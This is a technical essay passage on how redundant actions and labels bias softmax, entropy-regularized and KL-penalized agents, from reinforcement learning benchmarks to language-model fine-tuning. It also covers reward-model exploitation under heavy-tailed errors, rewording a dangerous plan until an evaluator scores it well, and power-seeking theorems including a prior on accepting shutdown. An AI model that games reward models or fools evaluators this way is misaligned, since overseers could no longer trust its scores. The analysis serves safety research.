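The count effect can reflect a real risk as well as a bookkeeping mistake. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest score, but its scores contain errors. The true value to the agent is 1 for the safe action and 0 for each dangerous variant. If each variant's score has its own independent error, a hundred variants give the agent a hundred chances to overrate one badly enough to choose it.

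The next table shows how often this agent chooses a dangerous action. The Gumbel errors have scale 0.5, and the normal errors have the same standard deviation, about 0.64. In the shared-errors column, all the dangerous variants share one Gumbel error, and the safe action has its own.

| Dangerous variants | Shared error | Independent Gumbel errors | Independent normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 13.5% |
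| 10 | 11.9% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| 100 | 11.9% | 93.1% | 80.8% |

The third column matches softmax exactly because the errors are independent and Gumbel-distributed. In this case, 93.1% is the right forecast for a hundred variants, and an analyst who merged them into one option would badly underestimate the risk. The exact rate depends on the error distribution, but the risk also rises with the number of variants when the errors are normally distributed.

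A fixed prior helps even in this case, provided the agent actually uses one. Suppose a KL-regularized agent with λ at 0.5 scores the safe action correctly and each dangerous variant with an independent normal error of the size just given. If the variants share a total prior probability of 1%, the agent chooses danger at most 0.31% of the time on average, slightly more than double the original 0.14%. This limit holds for any number of variants, because each new variant adds another chance of a high score but leaves every variant with a smaller share of the prior.

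This protection fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. A large enough crowd of variants would then contain some score so high that it outweighs any share of the prior. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result: with heavy-tailed errors, an agent can obtain arbitrarily high reward at almost no KL cost while doing no more good than the base. With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, weakening the penalty can instead lead to arbitrarily good outcomes. (This independence concerns an option's error and its own true value, rather than the errors of different options.)

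Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found inputs that were extremely improbable under the base model. Using the best of them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They warn that future reward models may have heavier tails, and doubt that the errors are independent of true value in practice.

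One can test whether extra labels give an action extra chances of being chosen by having the agent score the same action under several labels. The consequences are identical, so any differences between the scores are errors attached to the labels. If the scores always agree, the labels add no chances. If they vary as much as the scores of unrelated, equally good actions, each label is a separate chance. If the errors are partly correlated, the effect is in between, as in nested logit.

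It also helps to measure how often the agent takes the action under any of its labels. If this total rises with the number of labels even though their scores agree, the rise comes from the rule for turning scores into choices, and dividing the action's prior weight among its labels removes it. If the scores disagree, the scoring is unreliable. An evaluator that reads descriptions may give different scores to two descriptions of the same dangerous plan, even though the consequences are the same. Someone who can submit thousands of rewordings can then keep trying until one scores well.

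### Counting outcomes across goals

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) makes a different counting argument about whether AI agents tend to seek power. In its simplified game of Pac-Man, the player either dies immediately or survives and then gets a cherry or an apple. Payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A softmax chooser is more likely to survive than to die in four of the six.

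Their general theorem applies when one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn the smaller set into n different parts of the larger. For any payoff function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They prove this for softmax at every temperature, and also for agents that maximize payoff, minimize it or settle for anything good enough. This supports a counting claim about softmax choosers, but that claim is about different outcomes across many possible goals, whereas the count effect is about labels for the same outcome under a single goal. Giving the ghost a second name doesn't create a second outcome in their framework, and no payoff function over outcomes could value the two names differently.

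Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are distinct. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli count the screens an agent could be looking at after 1,000 steps. Far more of them are outside the first room than inside it, partly because an agent that leaves can collect more combinations of points and items. Some of these screens may differ only in the displayed score. The choice of what to count can even reverse the conclusion. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a case where the agent dies unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. Climbing down is one of five possible moves, so counting moves favours the other four, which lead to death. Counting later outcomes favours climbing down, because a living agent can reach more of them. They call a tendency that holds only over actions "less concerning" than one over final outcomes.

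The theorem also assumes that a chooser treats outcomes alike apart from their payoffs. For quantilizers, accordingly, they prove it only with a uniform base. An uneven prior can reverse the tendency. If the Pac-Man agent has λ = 1 and a prior of 99% on death and 0.5% on each fruit, survival is more likely in only two of the six cases. (Such a prior would be a strange choice for Pac-Man, but a designer might well want 99% on "accept being switched off".)

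Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that theorems of this kind assume very little about designers. We can't learn which reward functions people will choose by counting the possible ones, and he thinks proponents have to argue, rather than assume, that choosing well is hard. The objection resembles the one against counting labels, since giving every rearrangement of the payoffs equal weight is also a kind of uniform prior. The theorem still holds, but the objection weakens any forecast based on it.

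### Does padding the menu make an agent safer?

Ten safe labels make danger less likely under softmax, just as ten dangerous labels make it more likely. In the original example, they lower its probability from 11.9% to 1.3%. This is a real change in behaviour for an agent whose program samples from the list by softmax. Changing the prior on danger from 1/2 to 1/11 has the same effect, so the designer could set that prior instead of adding labels.

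Adding harmless options of other kinds also makes the useful action less likely. Suppose the designer adds eight ways of doing nothing, each with payoff 0. The probability of the dangerous action falls to 6.1%, but the probability of the useful safe action falls from 88% to 45%, and the agent is idle nearly half the time. When the agent does act, the ratio of dangerous to useful actions is the same as before.

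Padding the list with copies changes only the analyst's estimate if the agent doesn't choose by counting labels. Examples are an agent with a fixed prior and one that takes the highest score when all copies of an action share an error. An analyst who added more safe labels could report a falling risk while the agent's behaviour stayed the same. Padding also changes only the calculated ceiling for a quantilizer if the analyst assumes a uniform base but the agent samples from a record of human behaviour. Adding options that are new to the agent, rather than copies, may even make dangerous actions more likely, as the permit to sell in the square did for the rationally inattentive trader.

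Padding helps somewhat when the harmless options have independent errors, because each added option is another chance for a harmless one to look best. But the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels, while there is no limit to how much payoff a single dangerous variant can add. At λ = 0.5, it takes about 3,000 copies of the safe action to reduce the probability of a dangerous variant with payoff 5 to 50%, and about 295,000 to reduce it to 1%. Anyone who can add dangerous labels can undo the padding just as easily. Giving the dangerous variant a prior weight of zero would rule it out without any copies, if the designer can recognize it.

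## What do redundant actions do to reinforcement learning agents?

Redundant actions bias a reinforcement learning agent towards whichever outcome the most actions produce. If rewards are rare, the agent may never find one that depends on a different outcome. The usual cause is the entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices over actions, whether or not those actions lead to different outcomes.

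### What the entropy bonus pays for

In each state s, a reinforcement learning agent picks an action a, receives a reward and moves to a next state s′. The entropy bonus adds −λ·ln π(a|s) to the reward for each action taken, so a label that the agent rarely uses gets a larger bonus than a common one. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names soft actor-critic as a popular algorithm that uses this bonus.

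Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with an example in which two actions lead to the same next state and a third leads to another. The entropy bonus is largest when the agent takes each action a third of the time, but the agent then visits the shared state twice as often as the other one. To visit both states equally often, it would have to take the third action half the time.

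When every action has a certain result, the chain rule splits the entropy in two:

H(action) = H(next state) + average H(action given next state)

When each of the three actions has probability 1/3, the total entropy of 1.10 is the sum of 0.64 from variety in the next state and 0.46 from variety among actions that lead to the same state. Taking the third action half the time raises the next-state part to its maximum of 0.69 but lowers the total to 1.04, so the entropy bonus discourages this choice.

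### Paying for variety in next states

Baram and colleagues replace the entropy of actions with the entropy of next states. If results are certain, the bonus for an action becomes

−λ·ln(π(a|s) + η(s,a))

where the redundancy score η(s,a) is the total probability that the agent gives to other actions with the same result. Duplicates therefore earn what a single merged action would earn. With equal thirds, each of the two duplicates earns 0.41λ and the third action earns 1.10λ, which pushes the agent towards the third action until it takes it half the time. How the agent divides the other half between the duplicates doesn't matter, as in rational inattention.

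If the results of actions are partly random, the entropy of next states also includes randomness that the agent can't control. Baram and colleagues leave that part out because it is hard to estimate and because an agent that seeks out noise is hard to use for control. The remaining term is the KL divergence between the distribution of next states after action a and the distribution under the agent's average behaviour. It is close to zero when the action's results resemble what the agent usually gets.

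Computing this divergence directly would take a model that predicts next states, which is difficult when a state is a screen full of pixels. Baram and colleagues instead train a network on past moves to guess which action caused the change from s to s′. If q(a|s,s′) is the probability it gives to action a, then by Bayes' rule the divergence is the average of

ln(q(a|s,s′)/π(a|s))

In the example with equal thirds, two actions are equally likely to have caused a move to the shared state, so q is 1/2 and the expression is ln(3/2), or 0.41, as before. There are usually far fewer actions than states, which makes guessing the action easier than predicting the next state.

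### The four-room test

To isolate the effect, Baram and colleagues built a grid of four rooms. The agent starts at the bottom right and has 100 steps to reach a goal at the top left, which gives the only reward. Its actions are up, down, left and n copies of "right". As n grew, the ordinary soft actor-critic agent stayed near its starting point and failed to reach the goal. The agent with the next-state bonus reached it, and with 35 copies of "right" it chose far from uniformly among the action labels.

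The agent fails because softmax gives every label the same probability when payoffs are equal. Until it first reaches the goal, the agent has no reason to prefer any action, so with 35 copies of the action for going right, it tries to go right 92% of the time and left 2.6% of the time. Merging the copies would give each direction 25%.

The copies pulled the agent away from the goal because Baram and colleagues placed the goal on the other side. With the start on the left and the goal on the right, the same copies would probably have helped. The experiment therefore shows that labels can steer exploration, but it doesn't measure how often they steer it the wrong way in tasks that weren't designed to show this effect.

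### Atari games and simulated bodies

The Atari experiments come closer to such tasks. For four games, including *Breakout*, Baram and colleagues let the agent choose among all sequences of two moves, which turned 4 actions into 16 or 6 into 36. Many of these sequences have the same result. For *Seaquest* they kept the original 18 actions, which they expected to already include redundant ones. The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action and usually takes the one with the highest value. In several games the DQN gained nothing from the longer sequences, while the version that accounted for redundancy did better, sometimes by a wide margin.

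A DQN has no entropy bonus, but it explores by sometimes picking a random label, which favours duplicated results in the same way. The redundancy-aware version doesn't change these random picks. After each move, it records the same experience for every action that could plausibly have caused it, so the agent learns about all the labels in a group from one trial. Much of the gain probably comes from sharing data this way rather than from more even exploration. The method also copies the reward, so the agent would learn false rewards if two actions led to the same state but earned different ones.

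Baram and colleagues tested continuous control with simulated bodies, such as an ant and a humanoid, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. With dense rewards, where the agent earns something for progress at every step, the next-state bonus made almost no difference. With sparse rewards, where it earns nothing until it has covered a minimum distance, the bonus helped significantly. They conclude that redundancy is inherent in these tasks and that dense rewards hide it. The results also fit the size of the count effect, which is only λ·ln m, so frequent rewards that differ between actions easily outweigh it. In practice, redundancy seems to do little harm when the agent gets regular feedback.

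### Taking duplicates off the list

Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *No Prior Mask*, remove redundant actions. They measure the KL divergence between the next states that two actions lead to, group actions whose divergence is below a threshold ε, and keep one action from each group. In effect, the kept action gets the prior weight of one option and the others get zero. They repeated the four-room test with wind and with up to 32 copies of "right". The plain DQN learned more slowly or collapsed as the number of copies grew, and a DQN version of Baram and colleagues' method also got worse with many copies. The agent with the shortened action list learned quickly in every case.

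Redundant actions can arise without anyone adding copies. In one maze, the agent moves by switching four thrusters on or off, and opposite thrusters cancel. There are 16 combinations but only nine different movements, and four of the combinations leave the agent where it is. Choosing uniformly among the combinations therefore wastes 25% of steps, while choosing uniformly among the movements would waste 11%. In MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds, the agent has seven actions. When its hands are empty and nothing is in front of it, "pick up", "drop", "toggle" and "do nothing" all have no effect. When it faces a key, "pick up" has an effect, so the grouping has to depend on the state.

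Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much total reward the agent can lose by merging similar actions:

loss ≤ γ·r·√(2ε)/(1 − γ)²

Here r is the largest reward available in one step, and the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. The loss is zero for exact duplicates, but the guarantee is weak for similar actions. At the common value γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.05, the low end of the recommended range, allows a loss of about 3,100 times r, even though an agent's total discounted reward can't exceed 100 times r. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results with near-duplicates, which are an empirical finding.

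*Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines this grouping with the divergence that Baram and colleagues used. Within each group, the method keeps the actions with the largest share of the group's effect on the next state. It did better than Zhong and colleagues' method in mazes with 64 and 128 actions, in MiniGrid and in three Atari games. Keeping a random member of each group also worked better than always keeping the first. This choice could not matter if the actions in each group were exact duplicates, so the groups must have contained actions that differed.

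Taken literally, the rule also removes both copies of a duplicated action. It keeps an action only if its share of the group's effect exceeds a threshold. The best threshold tested was 0.8, and two identical actions have a share of one half each. Copying an action, which makes its result more likely under softmax, could therefore make that result unavailable under this rule.

All these methods judge actions by the state as the agent observes it. If the observed state leaves out something important, such as whether a robot scratched the floor while crossing the room, the methods will merge actions that aren't duplicates.

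### Softmax over steps and softmax over paths

An action can also be counted more than once if it begins several sequences of choices. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A on its own road, while the other two share a road and separate later. Suppose a driver applies softmax at each junction and scores each road by the best route it leads to. The two roads at A have equal scores, so the separate route gets probability 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Softmax over whole routes gives each route 1/3.

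Ziebart and colleagues wanted to infer what drivers care about from the routes they take, and they objected to modeling the choice one junction at a time. Such a model compares a route only with the alternatives at each junction, so routes with the same payoff can have different probabilities, and the best route may not be the most likely. In their example, the probabilities of three routes from A to B change when the same routes are driven from B to A.

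The two versions agree if the driver values each junction by its certainty equivalent, as in Ortega and Braun's decision trees. Under softmax, this log-sum-exp value is

V(s) = λ·ln Σ exp((R(a) + V(s_a))/λ)

R(a) is the reward for taking road a, and s_a is the junction it leads to. If every route has payoff U, the shared road is worth U + λ·ln 2 and the separate road is worth U. The driver then takes the shared road 2/3 of the time and chooses evenly at the fork, so each route has probability 1/3. In general, the probability of each step is exp((R(a) + V(s_a) − V(s))/λ). Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels the values of the junctions in between and leaves exp(total reward/λ) divided by a constant. This requires that each action has only one possible result and that later rewards are not discounted. When results are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that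 assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

They tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the path model's most likely route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route 53.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the step-by-step model. The path model also gave the actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability, in the geometric mean. But they had restricted it to a class of reasonably good routes, partly to limit the number of loops. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about softmax over every possible route, where poor routes could together gain a lot of weight because there are so many of them.

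### What if the later branches are duplicates?

If the two routes that share a road differ only in which lane the driver uses for the last hundred metres, it is sensible to give the third route 1/2 and each of these two 1/4. This matches the intuitive shares for the train and the two colours of bus. If the two routes differ as much from each other as from the third, equal thirds are more sensible.

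The step-by-step model handles the duplicates correctly only because the split comes late. If the driver had to choose the lane at A, the model would have three options there and give each 1/3. The path model gives each 1/3 wherever the split comes, so it is consistent but counts each duplicate as a separate option. Its error also grows with the number of forks. A route with ten trivial two-way forks has 1,024 labels and gets 99.9% of the trips when the only alternative is an equally good route with no forks. To get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 regardless of timing, one can use those weights as a prior over complete routes, with certainty equivalents that include the prior.

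Agents with an entropy bonus have log-sum-exp values too, so duplicate actions can affect where they choose to go. Suppose an agent can spend the rest of its time in either of two rooms that offer no reward. One has a single button that does nothing, and the other has ten. In the second room, the agent gets an entropy bonus of λ·ln 10, or 2.30λ, at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this adds up to 230λ, a hundred times the bonus from a single choice. A real reward elsewhere would have to be worth more than 230λ for the agent to leave.

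Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, simulated a similar pull toward states with more actions. In a room, their agent can move in eight directions or stay put, but in the middle of a narrow corridor it can only move left, move right or stay put. When the bonus for action entropy dominated, the agent stayed in the room. When a bonus for variety in the states visited dominated, it used the room and the corridor more evenly. The nine actions in the room lead to nine different squares, so the agent was drawn to real options, but redundant actions would attract it just as strongly.

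Grytskyy and colleagues also note that replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty is the same as adding λ·ln p(a|s) to the reward. If the ten buttons share the prior weight of one button, each has a weight of 1/10, and the added term of −2.30λ exactly cancels the bonus for having ten.

### Dividing up a continuous control

A steering angle is continuous, so someone has to choose how finely to divide it into separate actions. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, compare a grid of 9 velocities with a grid of 49 over the same range. They found that softmax performed worse on the finer grid, and they argue that the softmax policy moves towards a uniform distribution as the number of actions grows.

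Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, show that with N actions, the entropy bonus reduces the agent's total reward by at most λ·ln N/(1 − γ). This bound grows without limit as N increases. They warn that the resulting behaviour may be unsafe, since the small probabilities of many bad actions can add up.

This limit describes the worst case, in which the added actions are mostly bad. Dividing a continuous control into more evenly spaced settings does much less harm. Suppose an agent sets a steering control x between −1 and 1, the payoff is −|x|, and λ is 0.25. The table shows how a single choice changes as the number of settings grows.

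| Settings | Probability of the best setting | Average loss | Limit λ·ln N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 47% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 81 | 5% | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| Continuous | 0% | 0.23 | none |

The best setting loses almost all its probability, but mostly to close neighbours. With 81 settings, the agent still steers within 0.25 of the best setting 66% of the time, compared with 26% for a uniform choice. The average loss levels off because the added settings are spread evenly, as with Yellott's trays of drinks.

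### A bonus with a ceiling

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to replace the usual entropy with a version of Tsallis entropy, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis. The bonus is

(λ/2)·(1 − Σ π(a)²)

which can never exceed λ/2. For a single choice, the best probabilities are

π(a) = max(U(a)/λ − τ, 0)

with τ set so that they add up to one. Actions that fall too far below the best get exactly zero, which is why Lee and colleagues call the rule sparse. The bonus costs the agent less than λ/(2(1 − γ)) in total reward, however many actions there are. Nachum and colleagues found that their sparse method beat its softmax counterpart when there were many actions, including in control tasks with finely divided controls.

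The sparse rule limits the count effect without removing it. When the safe action has payoff 1 and the dangerous action has payoff 0, the sparse rule at λ = 0.5 never chooses danger, even with a million labels for it, while softmax chooses it 93% of the time with a hundred labels. At λ = 2, the sparse rule chooses danger 25% of the time with one label, and this approaches 50% as the labels multiply. The sparse rule also gives labels with the same payoff the same probability, so the red and blue buses still get two thirds of the trips.

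The sparse rule also depends on the grid. In the steering example it never loses more than 0.05, but as the grid gets finer, the agent's choices shrink to a narrow band around the best setting. The agent can get most of the capped bonus by spreading its choices over a few nearly identical settings, so it has little reason to try very different ones.

### Changing the units

Many agents choose actions from a continuous probability density f instead of a grid. The entropy bonus then uses differential entropy, −∫ f(x)·ln f(x) dx, which depends on the units of x. Expressing x in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100 to the differential entropy of every density. This doesn't change the best choice in a given state, but if the scale varies between states, the agent gets a larger bonus for being in states where its controls are expressed in larger numbers.

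Rescaling a control unevenly affects even a single choice. If y replaces x as the control, the differential entropy changes by the average of ln|dy/dx|, which depends on how the agent distributes its probability. Suppose all speeds between 1 and 100 km/h are equally good. An agent that maximizes entropy will drive below 10 km/h 9% of the time if it controls the speed, but 50% of the time if it controls the logarithm of the speed.

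The KL divergence from a base density m, ∫ f(x)·ln(f(x)/m(x)) dx, stays the same under a change of scale, because the change multiplies f and m by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Someone still has to choose m, and a density that is uniform in speed is a different base from one that is uniform in log speed.

### Where practice stands

The ordinary entropy bonus remains standard. For example, *SEAR* (2026), which trains agents to choose several actions at a time, starts from an objective that includes the differential entropy of the action distribution. In *RN-D*, Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that most continuous-control programs use a normal distribution for each control. They got better results by dividing each control into evenly spaced bins and applying softmax to the bins. They argue that the bins make training steadier, but they don't address how the spacing acts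 as a prior.

Developers of large game-playing systems have long used hand-written rules to block useless actions. Zhong and colleagues cite the systems for *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*, which block unavailable actions this way, and report that such rules cut one system's training time from 80 hours to 65. This works when developers know the game well enough to say which actions do nothing in each situation.

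Next-state entropy bonuses have not replaced the ordinary action-entropy bonus, partly because they require more computation. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) reports better results for its own method, which builds a constraint on action entropy into the network, than for a recent next-state method called Maximum Next-State Entropy. It also notes that the next-state method needs an additional network to estimate which action caused each change of state.

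Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) look further ahead than the next state. In *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, they base the bonus on the distribution of states and actions the agent will visit later, or on chosen features of them. With suitable features, two actions that lead to the same future would count as one, but the designer has to decide which features matter. Their later paper, *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, describes the best objective for exploration as an open question.

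## What counts as one action for a language model?

For judging harm, a language model's action should be what its response means or does, but training methods usually treat each token or whole string of tokens as an action. This mismatch matters little under a KL penalty, because the reference model's probabilities for different wordings of the same meaning add up. It matters more under an entropy bonus, which starts from equal weights for all tokens, including the many that make no sense in context.

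### Four ways to count one answer

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual set-up for reinforcement learning, in which the model's action is the next token. The model chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 128,000 tokens, and its choice is added to the text so far. The reward often comes only at the end, so one can also treat the whole response as a single action. A call to a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, is usually also a string of ordinary tokens, which a program recognizes and carries out.

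Suppose someone asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions, and the chatbot has only ten possible responses. Two are refusals, one starting with "Sorry" and the other with "I". The other eight are versions of the instructions that all start with "First" and differ from the second token on. A similar agent might act only through tools, with one for declining and three that each send the instructions. The table counts the options at each level. The softmax column assumes a payoff of 1 for refusing, 0 for giving the instructions and λ = 0.5.

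| Unit | Refusals | Harmful options | Harm, uniform prior | Harm, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | 1 | 33% | 6% |
| Whole response | 2 | 8 | 80% | 35% |
| Meaning | 1 | 1 | 50% | 12% |
| Tool call | 1 | 3 | 75% | 29% |

The payoffs are the same in every row, so the differences come only from the counting.

Someone who wants the instructions can use any of the eight versions, so only their combined probability matters for harm. If the model gives the instructions 1% of the time and uses all versions equally often, each version has a probability of 0.125%. With 10,000 versions, each would have a probability of one in a million, but the total would still be 1%. An evaluator who checked only the probability of one wording would badly underestimate the risk.

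The likeliest response can also mislead. Suppose each refusal has a probability of 20% and each of the eight versions of the instructions has a probability of 7.5%. The likeliest string is a refusal, but a model that samples its responses gives the instructions 60% of the time. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) mentions this "surface-form competition" among strings with the same meaning as a known influence on language models' probabilities. It lowers the probability of each string when a meaning has more phrasings, whereas the count effect raises the total probability of that meaning.

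### What a KL penalty does with paraphrases

Under the ideal solution of KL-regularized fine-tuning, versions of the instructions that earn the same reward behave like other duplicates. They split the weight the reference model gave to their meaning, so their total weight is the same whether there are eight versions or 10,000.

A single version that the reward model scored far too high could still raise the total sharply, like the one high-payoff variant among a hundred in the earlier example of a dangerous action.

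Training may also stop far from the ideal solution or be designed to reach a different one. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) omits the KL penalty to improve performance, as do some other recent methods for training reasoning. Without the penalty, the objective does not tie a meaning's total probability to its value under the reference model.

### Token by token or all at once?

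A language model gives probabilities for the next token, so it is natural to measure divergence one token at a time. The total is the same as for whole strings, provided one averages over the fine-tuned model's own responses. The reason is that a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as in the notation of Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*. If yₜ is token number t of response y, and hₜ is the prompt plus all the text before that token, then

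ln(π(y)/p(y)) = Σ ln(π(yₜ|hₜ)/p(yₜ|hₜ))

The average of the left-hand side over responses drawn from π is the KL divergence between strings. On the right, averaging over the next token at each position gives the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities there. So

KL(strings) = average of Σ KL(π(·|hₜ)‖p(·|hₜ))

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the instructions from 1% to 10% and makes the model always use the same version, while the two refusals remain equally likely. The first token contributes 0.144 nats to the KL divergence. After "First", the reference model spreads its probability evenly over eight continuations and the fine-tuned model always picks one, so the divergence there is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The fine-tuned model reaches that point 10% of the time, so the second token adds 0.208 nats. The total, 0.352 nats, equals the divergence computed directly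 over the ten strings.

The divergence over the two meanings is only 0.144 nats. The other 0.208 nats come from settling on one phrasing, which makes no difference to the person asking. Merging strings can never increase the divergence, by the data-processing inequality, so a cap on string-level divergence also limits how far the probabilities of meanings can move. But a model can use up much of the allowed divergence by learning a new tone or layout, without changing the content of its answers.

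Cohen and colleagues advise watching the total KL divergence rather than the average per token, which matters most for long responses. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, the smaller of the two budgets they tested.

### Entropy bonuses bring back the uniform prior

The same argument shows that the sum of token entropies along a response equals, on average, the entropy over strings. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, defines the entropy bonus as this sum. The optimal policy under this bonus is therefore a softmax over every possible string, nearly all of which are nonsense.

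Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the answer is a single token and only one of 128,000 possible tokens is correct, λ has to be below 0.085 for the model to choose it at least half the time. The threshold falls to 0.000085 for a 1,000-token answer with only one correct string. The incorrect strings have different text but the same reward, so they act like a vast number of labels for the same failure.

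Shen derives a limit on how far a model trained with the bonus can fall short of the best possible reward. Part of that limit simplifies to λ·ln(1/q), where q is the share of all strings of the maximum length that are optimal. With 128,000 tokens, a maximum length of 3,072 and one optimal string, ln(1/q) is about 36,000. The limit is too loose to predict test scores, but it explains why a bonus that works in robotics could fail for language models. In a small simulation with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one was.

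In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed the problem when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with an entropy bonus of weight 0.005. By step 40, the model's entropy had exploded. On a question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model had put almost all its probability for the first token on a few sensible choices. After training, the distribution was nearly uniform over the vocabulary, many meaningless tokens ranked near the top, and the response was gibberish. Jiang and colleagues suspect a chain reaction in which one odd token makes the next harder to predict. Entropy did not explode with a weight of 0.001.

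Wang and colleagues measured how much a strong bonus reduces accuracy. They trained the same model with GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks without a bonus, and 51.7%, 51.1% and 47.2% with bonuses of weight 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The weight of 0.01, which was harmless here, is twice the weight that ruined Jiang and colleagues' model, so a safe setting for one training run may not be safe for another.

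### Limiting the bonus to likely tokens

Jiang and colleagues then computed the entropy only over the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. They applied the entropy bonus only at the positions where the model was most uncertain, and aimed to keep entropy near its starting level rather than maximize it. Shen's method leaves out the least likely quarter or third of the tokens and adjusts the weight of the bonus during training.

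The table gives average scores on mathematics benchmarks. Both papers used AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Jiang and colleagues also used AIME 2025, and Shen also used MATH-Hard and Minerva Math.

| Model and measure | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | Restricted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single answers (Jiang and colleagues) | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority vote (Jiang and colleagues) | 48.7% | 49.2% | 54.6% |
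| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, single answers (Shen) | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-Qwen-1.5B, single answers (Shen) | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |

At these weights, the ordinary bonus raised the averages by less than one point. Restricting it added another 1.6 to 1.9 points on single answers. The larger gain of 5.4 points is for majority voting, which scores the model's most common answer after many attempts at each question. About three fifths of that gain comes from five more correct answers on the two AIME tests, which have 30 questions each. Shen compared each method's best checkpoint, chosen by test score, so those absolute figures are probably somewhat inflated.

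The restricted entropy bonus replaces a uniform prior over the vocabulary with a uniform prior over a shorter list. This removes many of the meaningless tokens, but a thought with four likely phrasings still counts as four actions. Shen suggests removing redundant tokens, as Baram and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues did for other kinds of agents, or grouping similar tokens before computing the entropy.

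### Measuring spread over meanings

Semantic entropy groups whole responses by meaning. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to a question, cluster those with the same meaning, add up the probabilities in each cluster and compute the entropy over the clusters. In the example with ten responses and a 1% chance of harm, the entropy is 0.76 over strings but 0.06 over meanings, because the model almost always refuses, in varying words.

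The number of phrasings an answer has can bias an estimate of its probability from a sample. Suppose two answers are equally likely, but one has a single phrasing and the other has 100 equally likely phrasings. Ten samples might contain the first answer five times and five different phrasings of the second, each with probability 0.5%. Adding up the probabilities of the distinct strings and rescaling gives the first answer about 95%, whereas counting the samples gives each answer 50%.

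Zhang and colleagues' training method, EMPO, needs no correct answers because it rewards each response by the share of sampled responses that have the same meaning. Suppose four of seven responses to a mathematics problem conclude that the answer is 12, two say 15 and one says 9. Each response that says 12 then earns 4/7, each that says 15 earns 2/7, and the one that says 9 earns 1/7, however they are worded. If responses were grouped by exact wording instead, all seven would normally earn 1/7 and the model would have nothing to learn from. Unlike an entropy bonus, EMPO lowers entropy, but only over meanings, so the model has no incentive to settle on one phrasing.

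EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%. GRPO, which unlike EMPO used the correct answers, reached 46.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, while GRPO reached 54.5%.

If the most common answer is wrong, the method reinforces the error. Zhang and colleagues try to limit this risk by skipping questions where semantic entropy is very high or very low. Cao and colleagues use semantic entropy more cautiously, to order the training questions from those with consistent answers to those with varied ones.

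### Who decides that two answers mean the same?

In both methods, a program groups responses by their final answers alone. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues use text-matching rules. For other subjects, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters judges whether two answers imply each other.

If the program gives one meaning two labels, the number of labels matters again. Suppose four of seven responses give the correct answer, two writing it as 0.5 and two as 1/2, while the other three agree on a wrong answer. With correct grouping, each correct response earns 4/7 and each wrong one 3/7. If the program treats 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, each correct response earns only 2/7 while each wrong one still earns 3/7, so training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

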